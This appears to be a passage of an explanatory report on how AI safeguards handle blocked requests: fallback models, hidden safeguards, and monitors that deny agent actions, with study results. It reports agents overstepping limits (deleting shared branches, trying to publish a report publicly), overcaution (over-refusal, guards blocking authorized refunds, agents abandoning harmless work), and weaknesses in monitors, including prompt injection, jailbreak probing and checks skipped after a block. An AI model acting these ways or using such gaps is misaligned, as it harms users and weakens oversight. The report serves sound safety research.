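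Evidence also suggests that reasoning models seldom switch between refusing and complying as they reason. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) trained probes on the first reasoning token's activations in four openly available models to predict whether the model would eventually refuse or comply. The probes were up to 88% accurate, after adjusting for the sizes of the two groups.

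To see whether later reasoning mattered, Ri and colleagues kept the first part of a line of reasoning and generated several final answers from it. If a fraction $q$ of these answers were refusals, they measured the disagreement as:

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure equals 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Its average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split. About 74% of the passages that seemed to weigh refusing against complying came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

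Self-ReSET may still work as described, because it trains models to do something the original models rarely do. But Ri and colleagues found that several other methods meant to encourage safety reasoning mainly made models refuse more, including on harmless requests. Self-ReSET's XSTest results don't clearly show that pattern, since the score fell slightly for Qwen3 8B and rose for the other two models. A safe answer after unsafe reasoning could still come from a learned tendency to refuse, with little reconsideration of the request.

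### Aiming for the most helpful permitted answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training, used for GPT-5, addresses what a model should say instead of a harmful answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that ordinary refusal training depends too much on how a request sounds. When they asked an earlier model, o3, for the same details of a fireworks ignition circuit, it gave full instructions if the request sounded like an engineering problem and refused if the wording was slightly more suspicious.

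Safe-completion training teaches the model to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It multiplies a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

For the student's essay on the history of chemical weapons, the scores might be:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
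|---|---|---|---|
| Essay with production instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with suggested reading | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Essay without production details | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. Adding the two scores instead would give the first essay a reward of 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, which are almost the same.

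The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They graded each safe answer from 1 to 4 for how well it served the user's stated goal. A bare refusal scored 1, and general safety information scored 2. An answer scored 3 if it met part of the request or offered an alternative that advanced the goal, and 4 if it met the request fully. Unlike a safe-or-unsafe label, this scale shows whether the model recovered the task or only ended safely.

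In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model scored over one point higher on prompts with apparent malicious intent, but its gains on harmless and ambiguous prompts were small. Users with legitimate needs are more likely to write harmless or ambiguous prompts, so the larger gain on apparently malicious ones probably consists mostly of better explanations and alternatives, not more completed tasks. The averages exclude unsafe answers, so the two models' scores don't cover exactly the same prompts.

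On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the gain was about half a point with no loss of safety. Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 other prompts about illegal behavior. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time, the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time, and the two tied otherwise. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

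GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. Among unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may not explain the whole difference.

These tests measured answers that the model wrote as safe completions from the start. They didn't interrupt a harmful answer and check whether the model could still produce the essay. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more narrowly steers a model's refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses.

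## Passing a blocked request to another model

An operator can also recover from a block without retraining the model by sending the same request to a different one, which Anthropic calls a fallback model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with this option in June 2026. When a classifier blocked a request on certain subjects, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, could answer instead.

### What the application receives

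Developers use Claude through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Besides the stop reason "refusal" mentioned earlier, a block usually comes with a category for the policy area. Anthropic lists five:

| Category | What the request might involve | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware or software exploits | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
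| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other violations of the usage policy | No |

The charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic applies them only in categories where it measures few false positives, but a biologist is still charged when a classifier blocks a harmless question.

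The category also helps the developer decide what to do next. A "reasoning_extraction" block often has an innocent cause, such as an answer template with a field named "reasoning". Anthropic recommends no fallback model in this case. It recommends changing the prompt, for example to ask for a short explanation instead, even though rewording a blocked request can look like an attack.

If the block comes partway through an answer and no other model takes over, Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial text. For the phishing handout, that means discarding the two useful paragraphs and the fragment of the third.

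The developer also has to deal with the conversation history. Anthropic's sample code uses the most drastic of the reset options it gives, which is to empty the whole list of messages. The user can then get a normal reply to the next message, but the model no longer has the user's earlier messages. Newer advice on the same page is to retry on another model instead of only resetting the history, because the same model will usually be blocked again.

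### Handing over before and during an answer

Anthropic's own apps automatically rerun a blocked request on Opus in the same conversation, show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it, according to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research. Through the API, a blocked request stays blocked unless the developer turns on fallback, according to Fable 5's system card. The developer can name up to three models to try in order, or let Anthropic choose one based on the category.

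Suppose a developer has chosen the automatic option, and a classifier blocks a request before Fable 5 has written anything:

1. The API checks whether the category has a recommended fallback model. If it doesn't, the application receives the block.
2. If it does, the API runs the same request on that model, which may have classifiers of its own. If they block the request too, the application receives that second block.
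3. Otherwise, the application receives a single response. It starts with a marker that records which model gave way to which, and the category of the block.
4. The response also lists every attempt, so the developer can see what each one cost.

A handover makes the user wait longer for the first word, because the wait includes the blocked attempt. Only a classifier's block triggers a handover, not a refusal by Fable 5 itself. If the fallback model is overloaded, the application gets the original block, so a developer who expects many handovers needs enough capacity on the fallback model.

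When a block interrupts a streamed answer, the user has already seen some of the text. The API inserts the marker at that point, and the fallback model continues from the partial text without the first model's reasoning or tool calls. If the answer isn't streamed, the API leaves out the partial text, and the fallback model starts over without seeing it.

For the phishing handout, streaming would preserve the two good paragraphs. But Opus would have to continue from the fragment of the third, which might already contain the start of the fake bank message. Models are more likely to write something harmful after a harmful opening, so this is a worse starting point than the original request. Starting over avoids the problem, but the weaker model then has to write the whole handout.

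A late block is also expensive. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that this was double the price of Opus. Without discounts for stored text, a request with 20,000 tokens of input and a 1,000-token answer would cost 25 cents on Fable 5. If a cybersecurity classifier blocked the request before any output, the developer would pay only for the Opus answer, about 13 cents. If the block came after 600 tokens of output, the developer would pay for both attempts, about 35 cents, for an answer written at least partly by Opus.

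Switching models during a long conversation adds another cost. A service can store the part that a model has already processed and charge less for reusing it, but a second model has to process and store that part again. Anthropic offers a credit for this cost. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which also sells access to Fable 5, the developer has to redeem the credit within five minutes and resend the original conversation unchanged, according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*. The developer can add the partial answer to the end for the second model to continue, or leave it out to get a fresh answer.

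Other providers have reported blocks differently. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returned an error when its filter blocked a prompt, but marked a blocked answer with the finish reason "content_filter". Google's Gemini API gave "SAFETY" as the finish reason and withheld the blocked text. Developers using either service had to arrange any retry on another model themselves.

### The rest of the conversation

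After a handover partway through an answer, the conversation contains material from two models. Some of it has to come out before the application sends the history back with the user's next message:

| Material in the answer | What to do on the next turn |
|---|---|
| Text from either model | Keep it |
| The marker where one model took over | Keep it in exactly the same place |
| Reasoning from before the handover | Drop it |
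| A call, made before the handover, to a tool that the developer's application runs | Drop it |
| A call, made before the handover, to a tool that Anthropic's servers run | Keep it if it has a result, otherwise drop it |
| Anything after the last handover | Keep it |

The rule about the application's own tools could cause an agent to repeat an action. If the application runs each tool call as soon as it arrives, it may already have sent an email when the block comes. Dropping the call then leaves the second model with no record of that email, so the model might send it again. A developer could avoid this by waiting for the response to finish before running any tool calls, or by keeping a separate log of completed actions.

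For about an hour after a handover, the API sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. The history usually still contains whatever triggered the block, so retrying Fable 5 on every turn would probably mean paying for repeated blocks. To recognize the conversation, the API stores a short code computed from the messages rather than the messages themselves.

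Sticky routing also prolongs the effect of a false positive. If a classifier wrongly blocks a user's harmless question about a virus, and the user then spends 40 minutes on a spreadsheet, Opus may do all the spreadsheet work. Those later answers have no handover marker because no classifier blocked the requests for them. Each response still identifies the model that wrote it. In Anthropic's apps, the model menu stays on Opus until the user changes it back.

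The user may not have written the text that caused the switch. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that the classifiers for the later Claude Opus 5 also check files, search results and other material the model reads, any of which can trigger a handover to Opus 4.8. When an agent delegates work to other model calls, those calls don't inherit the fallback setting. If the developer sets it only for the main agent, a block on one of the delegated calls can still stop part of the job.

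### Why hand over to a weaker model?

The argument for handover depends on the fallback model being somewhat weaker than the original. Many blocked requests are harmless, especially when the developer has set a wide safety margin, and the fallback model can answer most of them well. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". If the request is harmful, the weaker model can give less help. Anthropic makes this argument about biology, where Opus 5 later replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. It adds that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months.

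Passing a blocked request to a weaker model substantially reduces the risk only when the harm requires the stronger model's abilities. Designing a dangerous virus might require them, but writing a convincing phishing email doesn't. Opus could probably write one about as well as Fable 5, so passing it that request would do little to reduce the risk. This may be part of why Anthropic decides separately for each model and category whether to pass on blocked requests, and lets some blocks stand.

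Handover also helps less when people need the stronger model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus after the August update to the biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newer model also still redirects penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). A drug developer who is switched to Opus can continue the conversation and may get useful help, but may not be able to finish the task.

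For these users, Anthropic has set up verification programs that give approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards. Verifying who is asking, rather than inferring it from the request, suits dual-use work. At the September launch, only certain US organizations had access.

### What users of Claude Fable 5 got

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a handover, but the rate varies widely by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw a handover on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Another company, Vals AI, found that the classifiers blocked nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

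Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 93.18% and 55.56%. If both scores come from the same set of answers, the gap means that Opus correctly answered about 38% of the test's questions after Fable 5 was blocked. At most 44% of the questions can have been blocked, so Opus got at least 85% of those right.

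This is good evidence that handover can correct false positives, because exam questions like these are legitimate requests. But the questions are also short, and each has a single correct answer. Blocks made much less difference on Vals AI's overall index, where the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that agents carry out with tools, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished itself. When the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, sometimes partway through a task, the pass rate was 17.6%. The two groups contain different tasks, and the diverted ones might have been harder, so the 5-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the handover.

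The diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder than the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 finished itself and 24.0% of all tasks, so it apparently did no worse on the diverted ones. Opus 4.8 working alone passed only 15.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 finished itself, so the use of a weaker model is a likely cause of the lower score. The published figures aren't fully consistent, however. The evaluators reported that the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, but Fable 5's combined score of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted, if every task counted equally.

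Another test shows what happened when Anthropic widened the safeguards. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had the new cybersecurity classifier that also flagged more ordinary coding. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares its scores before and after:

| Test | June release | July release |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, overall | About 65% | 54.8% |
| Building integrations between software systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
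| Debugging from records of running software | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents (professional services work) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The middle two rows are the two parts of APEX-SWE, a software engineering test. Nearly all the loss was in debugging, as one would expect if the new classifier caused it, since investigating a fault can look much like searching for a vulnerability. The July release still scored 9.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on APEX-SWE. A developer who switched permanently to Opus to avoid the handovers would therefore have lost another 9.5 points, nearly as many as had already been lost with the new classifier.

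How testers count blocks can also distort comparisons between models. In Anthropic's own results for AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1%. But Fable 5 got zero on every task where the safeguards were triggered, while Opus completed such tasks for Fable 5.1. This difference probably accounts for some of the apparent improvement, and may also explain why Fable 5 scored below the less capable Opus 5, which got 26.9%.

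Anthropic has since made handovers less common. It expects Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards to step in about 60% less often per session in Claude Code than Fable 5's did, partly because the new model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the earlier interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

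### Safeguards that users couldn't see

A user who knows about a block can rephrase the request, try another model or complain. At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that Anthropic had chosen to hide, so users couldn't respond to it in these ways. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips.

According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic might do this by changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its behavior, or using a small set of extra weights. The launch announcement listed the subjects on which users would see a handover, but didn't mention this one.

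Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations had produced 0.1% of the traffic and all of the affected requests, about 30% of their requests would have been weakened. The true share was probably lower, since companies that build AI models are likely to be heavy users.

#### Anthropic's reasons

The company restricted this work because Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. The company's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms.

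Anthropic said it hid the restriction because people can probe a safeguard they can see (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can target a narrower set of requests and so produce very few false positives.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the technique that Trajectory Labs tried against Opus 4.8, repeatedly changes a prompt based on whether the classifier flagged the last version. An answer that is slightly worse than usual doesn't give an attacker as clear a signal. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical essay, makes this argument on Anthropic's behalf, but asks why the company didn't also hide its safeguards for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous.

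#### The critics' case

Jonathon Ready, a developer who trains small ranking models for a travel app, was among the first to draw attention to the policy. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), he objected that users couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from a confused model, an impossible problem or a hidden restriction. If 5% of answers are bad for ordinary reasons, then out of 10,000 requests, 500 would get a bad answer for those reasons and Anthropic would deliberately weaken the answers to about three. Users couldn't tell which three, so they would have reason to suspect every bad answer.

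*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that people can't report false positives they don't know about. Anthropic would lose feedback that had helped it improve earlier classifiers, and could widen the restriction without outsiders noticing. Some AI safety researchers also hesitated to use Fable 5, because their work can closely resemble the development of new models.

Other critics focused on fairness and power. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, researcher Nathan Lambert accused Anthropic of misleading its users and asked why it hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for other subjects. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was restricting for others.

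#### The reversal

Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. Requests that triggered it would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the block. The company warned that users might see more false positives as a result. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

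One commenter on the critical essay reported being switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The commenter wrote that the work was so good that they knew about the switch only from the notice. This is a single anecdote, but it supports both sides of the argument, because the weaker model was good enough for the task and the user couldn't have detected a silent substitution.

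By September, Anthropic was charging for blocks in the "frontier_llm" category, citing the low volume of false positives it had measured there. A classifier that blocks very few requests will produce few false positives even if most of its blocks are wrong, so a low volume doesn't establish that this one is accurate.

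## Agents that are denied an action and continue the task

When an agent acts through tools, a monitor can block a single action, give the reason, and let the same model continue the task. This approach, called deny-and-continue, is an alternative to passing the blocked request to a second model.

An agent acts by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as an email tool with an address and a message. Separate software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from. The call has no effect until the software runs the tool, so a monitor can check it first.

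The monitor can also judge the whole action, whereas a streaming classifier has to estimate from a partial answer what the rest will say. If the monitor blocks a tool call, the software can return the reason in place of the tool's result. The agent can then respond to the denial much as it would to any other failed call.

### One denied command in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. Some exist only on the programmer's computer, and others sit on a server that colleagues share. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, the agent listed the shared branches, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, the command goes through these steps:

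1. Fixed rules determine whether the action needs a check at all. Tools that only read or search files are exempt. So are edits to files inside the project, which the programmer can review later. Deleting shared branches is neither, so it goes to the classifier.
2. The classifier's first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without any reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. It flags the deletion.
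3. The second stage goes over the same material and reasons before it decides. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the local branches, so the block stands.
4. The software returns the denial to the agent as the tool's result, with the reason and the instruction to find a safer path. The agent might delete only local branches, or ask which shared ones should go.
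5. If the agent reaches the limit of three denials in a row or 20 in total, auto mode turns to the programmer, or ends the process if nobody is there to answer.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. But the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. Anthropic tried giving the classifier the full record, which made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that users had plainly asked for.

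The two stages make different mistakes:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage flags about 850 and the second releases about 810 of them, which leaves 40 wrongly blocked. The second stage also releases some dangerous actions that the first caught. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

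Random errors would almost never trigger the limits on denials. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would need to take about 5,000 harmless actions to receive 20 mistaken denials. But errors tend to cluster, because a classifier that wrongly blocks one legitimate action will probably block the agent's next version of it. Three denials in a row therefore suggest either that the agent keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want or that the classifier keeps blocking something legitimate, and a person can tell which.

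### From an option to the default

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise customers had to turn it on themselves at first, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing that.

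The company's case for the change is that people approve almost everything. Users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But their rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

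That comparison favors auto mode over approving actions out of habit, but not over reviewing them carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode for such work and verifies every call by hand.

Denials are fairly common. A developer on another Gusto team found at least one denial in roughly 10% of the team's session transcripts since mid-May. Vorwerck cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial.

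Anthropic reports that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. In one internal case, after a report failed to upload to a company drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied this and asked the user what to do. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude responds safely, but several research groups have measured what agents do after a denial.

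### Telling the agent which rule it broke

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, tested whether an explanation helps. Their monitor applies explicit rules written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A permit allows a type of action, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules an action out. For a proposed call and its circumstances, $c$, the monitor decides as follows:

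$$\text{allow}(c) \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{r} r(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c)\ \wedge\ \text{no errors}$$

The monitor allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and it can evaluate all of these rules, so missing information leads to a denial. Suppose an agent tries to exchange an item in a customer's order. A permit covers exchanges, and the customer is logged in and owns the order but hasn't confirmed the exchange, so the monitor denies the call. If the agent asks the customer and gets a yes, it can send the same call again and the monitor will allow it.

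The researchers ran five small and medium-sized Qwen models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Another language model played the customer. Each model did every task three times: without a monitor, with a monitor that said only that the call had not run, and with one that also named the broken rule and added a hint. The two monitored conditions compare as follows:

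| | Bare denial | Denial with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later ran, once the agent met the missing requirement | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Giving a reason for the denial reduced how often the agent's next attempt was the identical, still-disallowed call, from 30% to 22%. The rise in recoveries is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.02$), but the rise in completed tasks could easily be ($p = 0.13$). Without any monitor, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks.

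The 14 additional recoveries could have raised the task completion rate by at most about one percentage point, because the agents attempted 1,390 tasks in each condition. The agents completed about three-quarters of the tasks in which they recovered after a denial, compared with about 35% of those in which they were denied an action and didn't recover. Some of that gap may be because the tasks with recoveries were easier.

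The 9.1% also looks worse than it is, because many denied calls should never run. Sankar and colleagues sorted all 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them. In 191 cases the agent had already done the action, and in 153 the policy didn't allow it at all. In another 534, the agent needed a different tool because it had called one that wasn't its own, mostly one on the customer's phone. These three groups make up 54% of the denials. Even a perfect response to them wouldn't have counted as a recovery, since the measure counts only denied actions that later run.

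For some of the rest, software could find the correction without the model's help. In 252 denials, the only problem was one value in the call. The researchers wrote a program that tries nearby values and proves that the policy allows the result. It found a permitted version of 88 calls, typically in two milliseconds, and 64 of the permitted versions sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, because the researchers ran the program after the tasks finished. A permitted call also isn't necessarily what the customer wants, so a developer would have to specify which changes are acceptable.

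Explaining a denial doesn't help if the policy leaves no permitted way to do the task. In a second set of tests, the monitor let agents read records but not change them. Attacks through planted or malicious instructions mostly failed, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The rate held steady, at about 75%, only for the phone company, where those tasks rarely required changes.

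Checking tool calls also does not catch harm in the agent's written replies. Attacks that needed only a harmful reply, such as a false statement of company policy, still succeeded 30.2% of the time with the monitor, compared with 41.0% without it.

Some agents respond to a denial by trying to reach the forbidden result another way, so the monitor has to apply the same policy to every later call. LeanGuard applied its policy this way, and none of the calls it blocked ever ran.

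### Two guards that block different things

An agent is harder to keep on task when the user tries to manipulate it. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers who try to talk a shop's assistant into breaking its policy. In one scenario, a customer returning a speaker wants the refund as a new gift card, sent to an email address the shop has not approved. If the assistant keeps refusing through the customer's excuses and appeals, the customer gives in and asks for a refund to a gift card already on the account, which the policy allows.

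The assistant passes only if it never calls a forbidden tool and the shop's database ends in the expected state. An assistant that remains suspicious and refuses the permitted refund therefore fails the second condition. The researchers tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, each on 153 manipulative conversations and 207 legitimate ones.

They also compared two guards. Tool-Guard applies fixed rules to the proposed call, the database and the results of earlier lookups. Policy-Guard is a language model that also reads the conversation. When either one blocks a call, it returns a message to the assistant that names the missing requirement and suggests a permitted next step.

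| | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked | 1,541 | 1,948 |
| Calls blocked | 109 (7.1%) | 627 (32.2%) |
| Conversations with a block that still reached the safe state | 100 (91.7%) | 331 (64.6%) |
| Legitimate conversations in which the guard blocked an authorized call and never approved it | 0 | 101 (8.1%) |

The last row probably explains much of the difference in the row above. Of the 101 legitimate conversations in which Policy-Guard never approved the authorized call, 100 failed. In one of these failures, the shop's back office had already approved a refund. The assistant found the approval and read the details back to the customer, who clearly confirmed them. Policy-Guard blocked the refund three times for lack of separate proof that a review had taken place, although under the shop's policy the approval was that proof. Its explanations were clear enough, but the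 assistant couldn't supply separate proof because none existed, and it eventually handed the customer to a human colleague.

Policy-Guard intervened in almost five times as many conversations as Tool-Guard, including some in which the fixed rules could not have detected a problem. For example, a customer may mention that they can no longer open their email inbox, then ask for a password-reset link to be sent to that address, which is on file. The details of the tool call are all correct, and only the conversation shows that the customer needs a different procedure. Tool-Guard's higher rate therefore doesn't mean that agents recover better from the same blocks.

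An assistant can also reach a "safe state" without completing the task. In nine of the 17 types of manipulative scenario, the correct ending leaves the database unchanged, so refusing and stopping there is enough. The 91.7% therefore measures a mix of safe endings and finished tasks.

Separating the two kinds of failure shows what the guards achieved. The researchers report how often a manipulative conversation failed in any way, and how often it involved a forbidden call or an unauthorized change. The difference is the share that failed only because the assistant didn't complete the permitted alternative:

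| Share of manipulative conversations | No guard | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in any way | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Involved a forbidden call or unauthorized change | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Failed only to complete the permitted alternative | 22.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |

Both guards cut forbidden actions by at least half, but neither reduced how often the assistant failed to finish legitimate work. A guard acts only when the assistant proposes a call, so it has nothing to act on when the assistant has stopped trying to help and proposes no calls.

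### When the block itself was a mistake

The effect of a denial depends heavily on whether the denial was right. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied AttriGuard, a defense against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. AttriGuard tests whether the agent would still make a tool call if outside text had less control over the agent.

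The researchers ran 14 tasks with ordinary outside text, with added text that agreed with the user, and with added text that contradicted the user. They ran each combination five times with AttriGuard and five times without it, for a total of 420 runs. With contradictory text, the agent carried out the unauthorized action in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. It did what the user had authorized in 38 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 47 of 70 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

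In the runs with contradictory text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine proposals that the user had authorized, and the user did not get the authorized result in any of those cases.

This asymmetry makes sense because, after a correct block, the agent can still fulfill the user's original request by taking the right action. A mistaken block denies the right action itself, so an agent that respects the denial may have no other way to complete the task. The 22 blocks come from repeated runs of at most 14 tasks, so they represent fewer than 22 independent cases, but Policy-Guard's 100 failures out of 101 fit the same pattern.

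Anthropic's experience with auto mode seems to contradict this, since the company says a false positive usually requires only a single retry. The type of work may account for the difference. A coding agent can often reach the same result with a narrower command or a different tool. But a transfer to a particular person has only one correct recipient, so if the monitor blocks it, the agent has no harmless variant to try.

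In a separate test based on 24 pairs of actions, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones, and the data couldn't establish a real difference between the two rates. One difficulty for such defenses is that agents legitimately depend on outside information. For example, if a user asks for a transfer to Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look it up. Ahad and colleagues measured a related signal, which compares how much the user's request and outside text each contribute to an action. When they moved a required value from the request to a legitimate tool's result, the same action looked more like an attack in all 24 cases.

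### Protections that disappear after a block

A denial can also weaken the checks on later actions. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, a block sometimes caused the next batch of tool calls to skip the usual check. This affected 18 of the 168 sensitive calls that agents made with the defense on. Fifteen of the 18 did what the user had authorized, two carried out the unauthorized action, and one did neither. This is a fault in one version of one program, but it wouldn't show up in a test that didn't measure what happened after the block.

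*The Detour Is the Danger* (November 2026) found that a recovery path can drop protections unless something guides the agent to an equivalent path. Suppose a monitor stops an agent from sending a patient's records through an encrypted service because the recipient's address is out of date. If the agent then sends the records to the correct address by ordinary email, it fixes the stated problem and finishes the task, but loses the encryption. A denial that said "update the address and use the same service" would let the agent finish the task and keep the encryption. This is a reason for a monitor to state what the new attempt must preserve, as well as what was wrong with the old one.

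### Giving up too soon

Agents can also lose harmless work without any monitor blocking them. The 55 runs with lost work mentioned earlier came from *AgentGuard*, which adds written rules to the agent's instructions and never intercepts a call. Its results therefore concern an agent that holds itself back. The developers derived 15 rules from 461 records of past failures. One rule prohibits weakening a failing test unless the task calls for changing it.

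The 100 test tasks suit the question of recovery well, because each one mixes legitimate steps with a single step that is unsafe, impossible or unclear. The agent, Claude Code with the small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, did each task three times with the rules and three times without. Reviewers compared the results and found that the rules had these effects on the 300 runs:

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
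|---|---|
| Prevented a bad action, with no harmless work lost | 100 |
| Prevented a bad action, but harmless work was lost | 29 |
| Only lost harmless work | 25 |
| Caused a bad action | 6 |
| Caused a bad action and lost harmless work | 1 |
| No effect that reviewers could attribute to the rules | 139 |

The 55 runs combine the groups of 29, 25 and 1. In more than half of them, the rules also prevented something bad, so the agent was right to stop at one step but wrong to abandon others. The agent avoided every bad action, handled the problem step correctly and finished all the feasible legitimate work in 35.0% of runs with the rules, up from 21.7% without them. The rules therefore helped more often than they hurt, though the agent still fell short in almost two-thirds of its runs.

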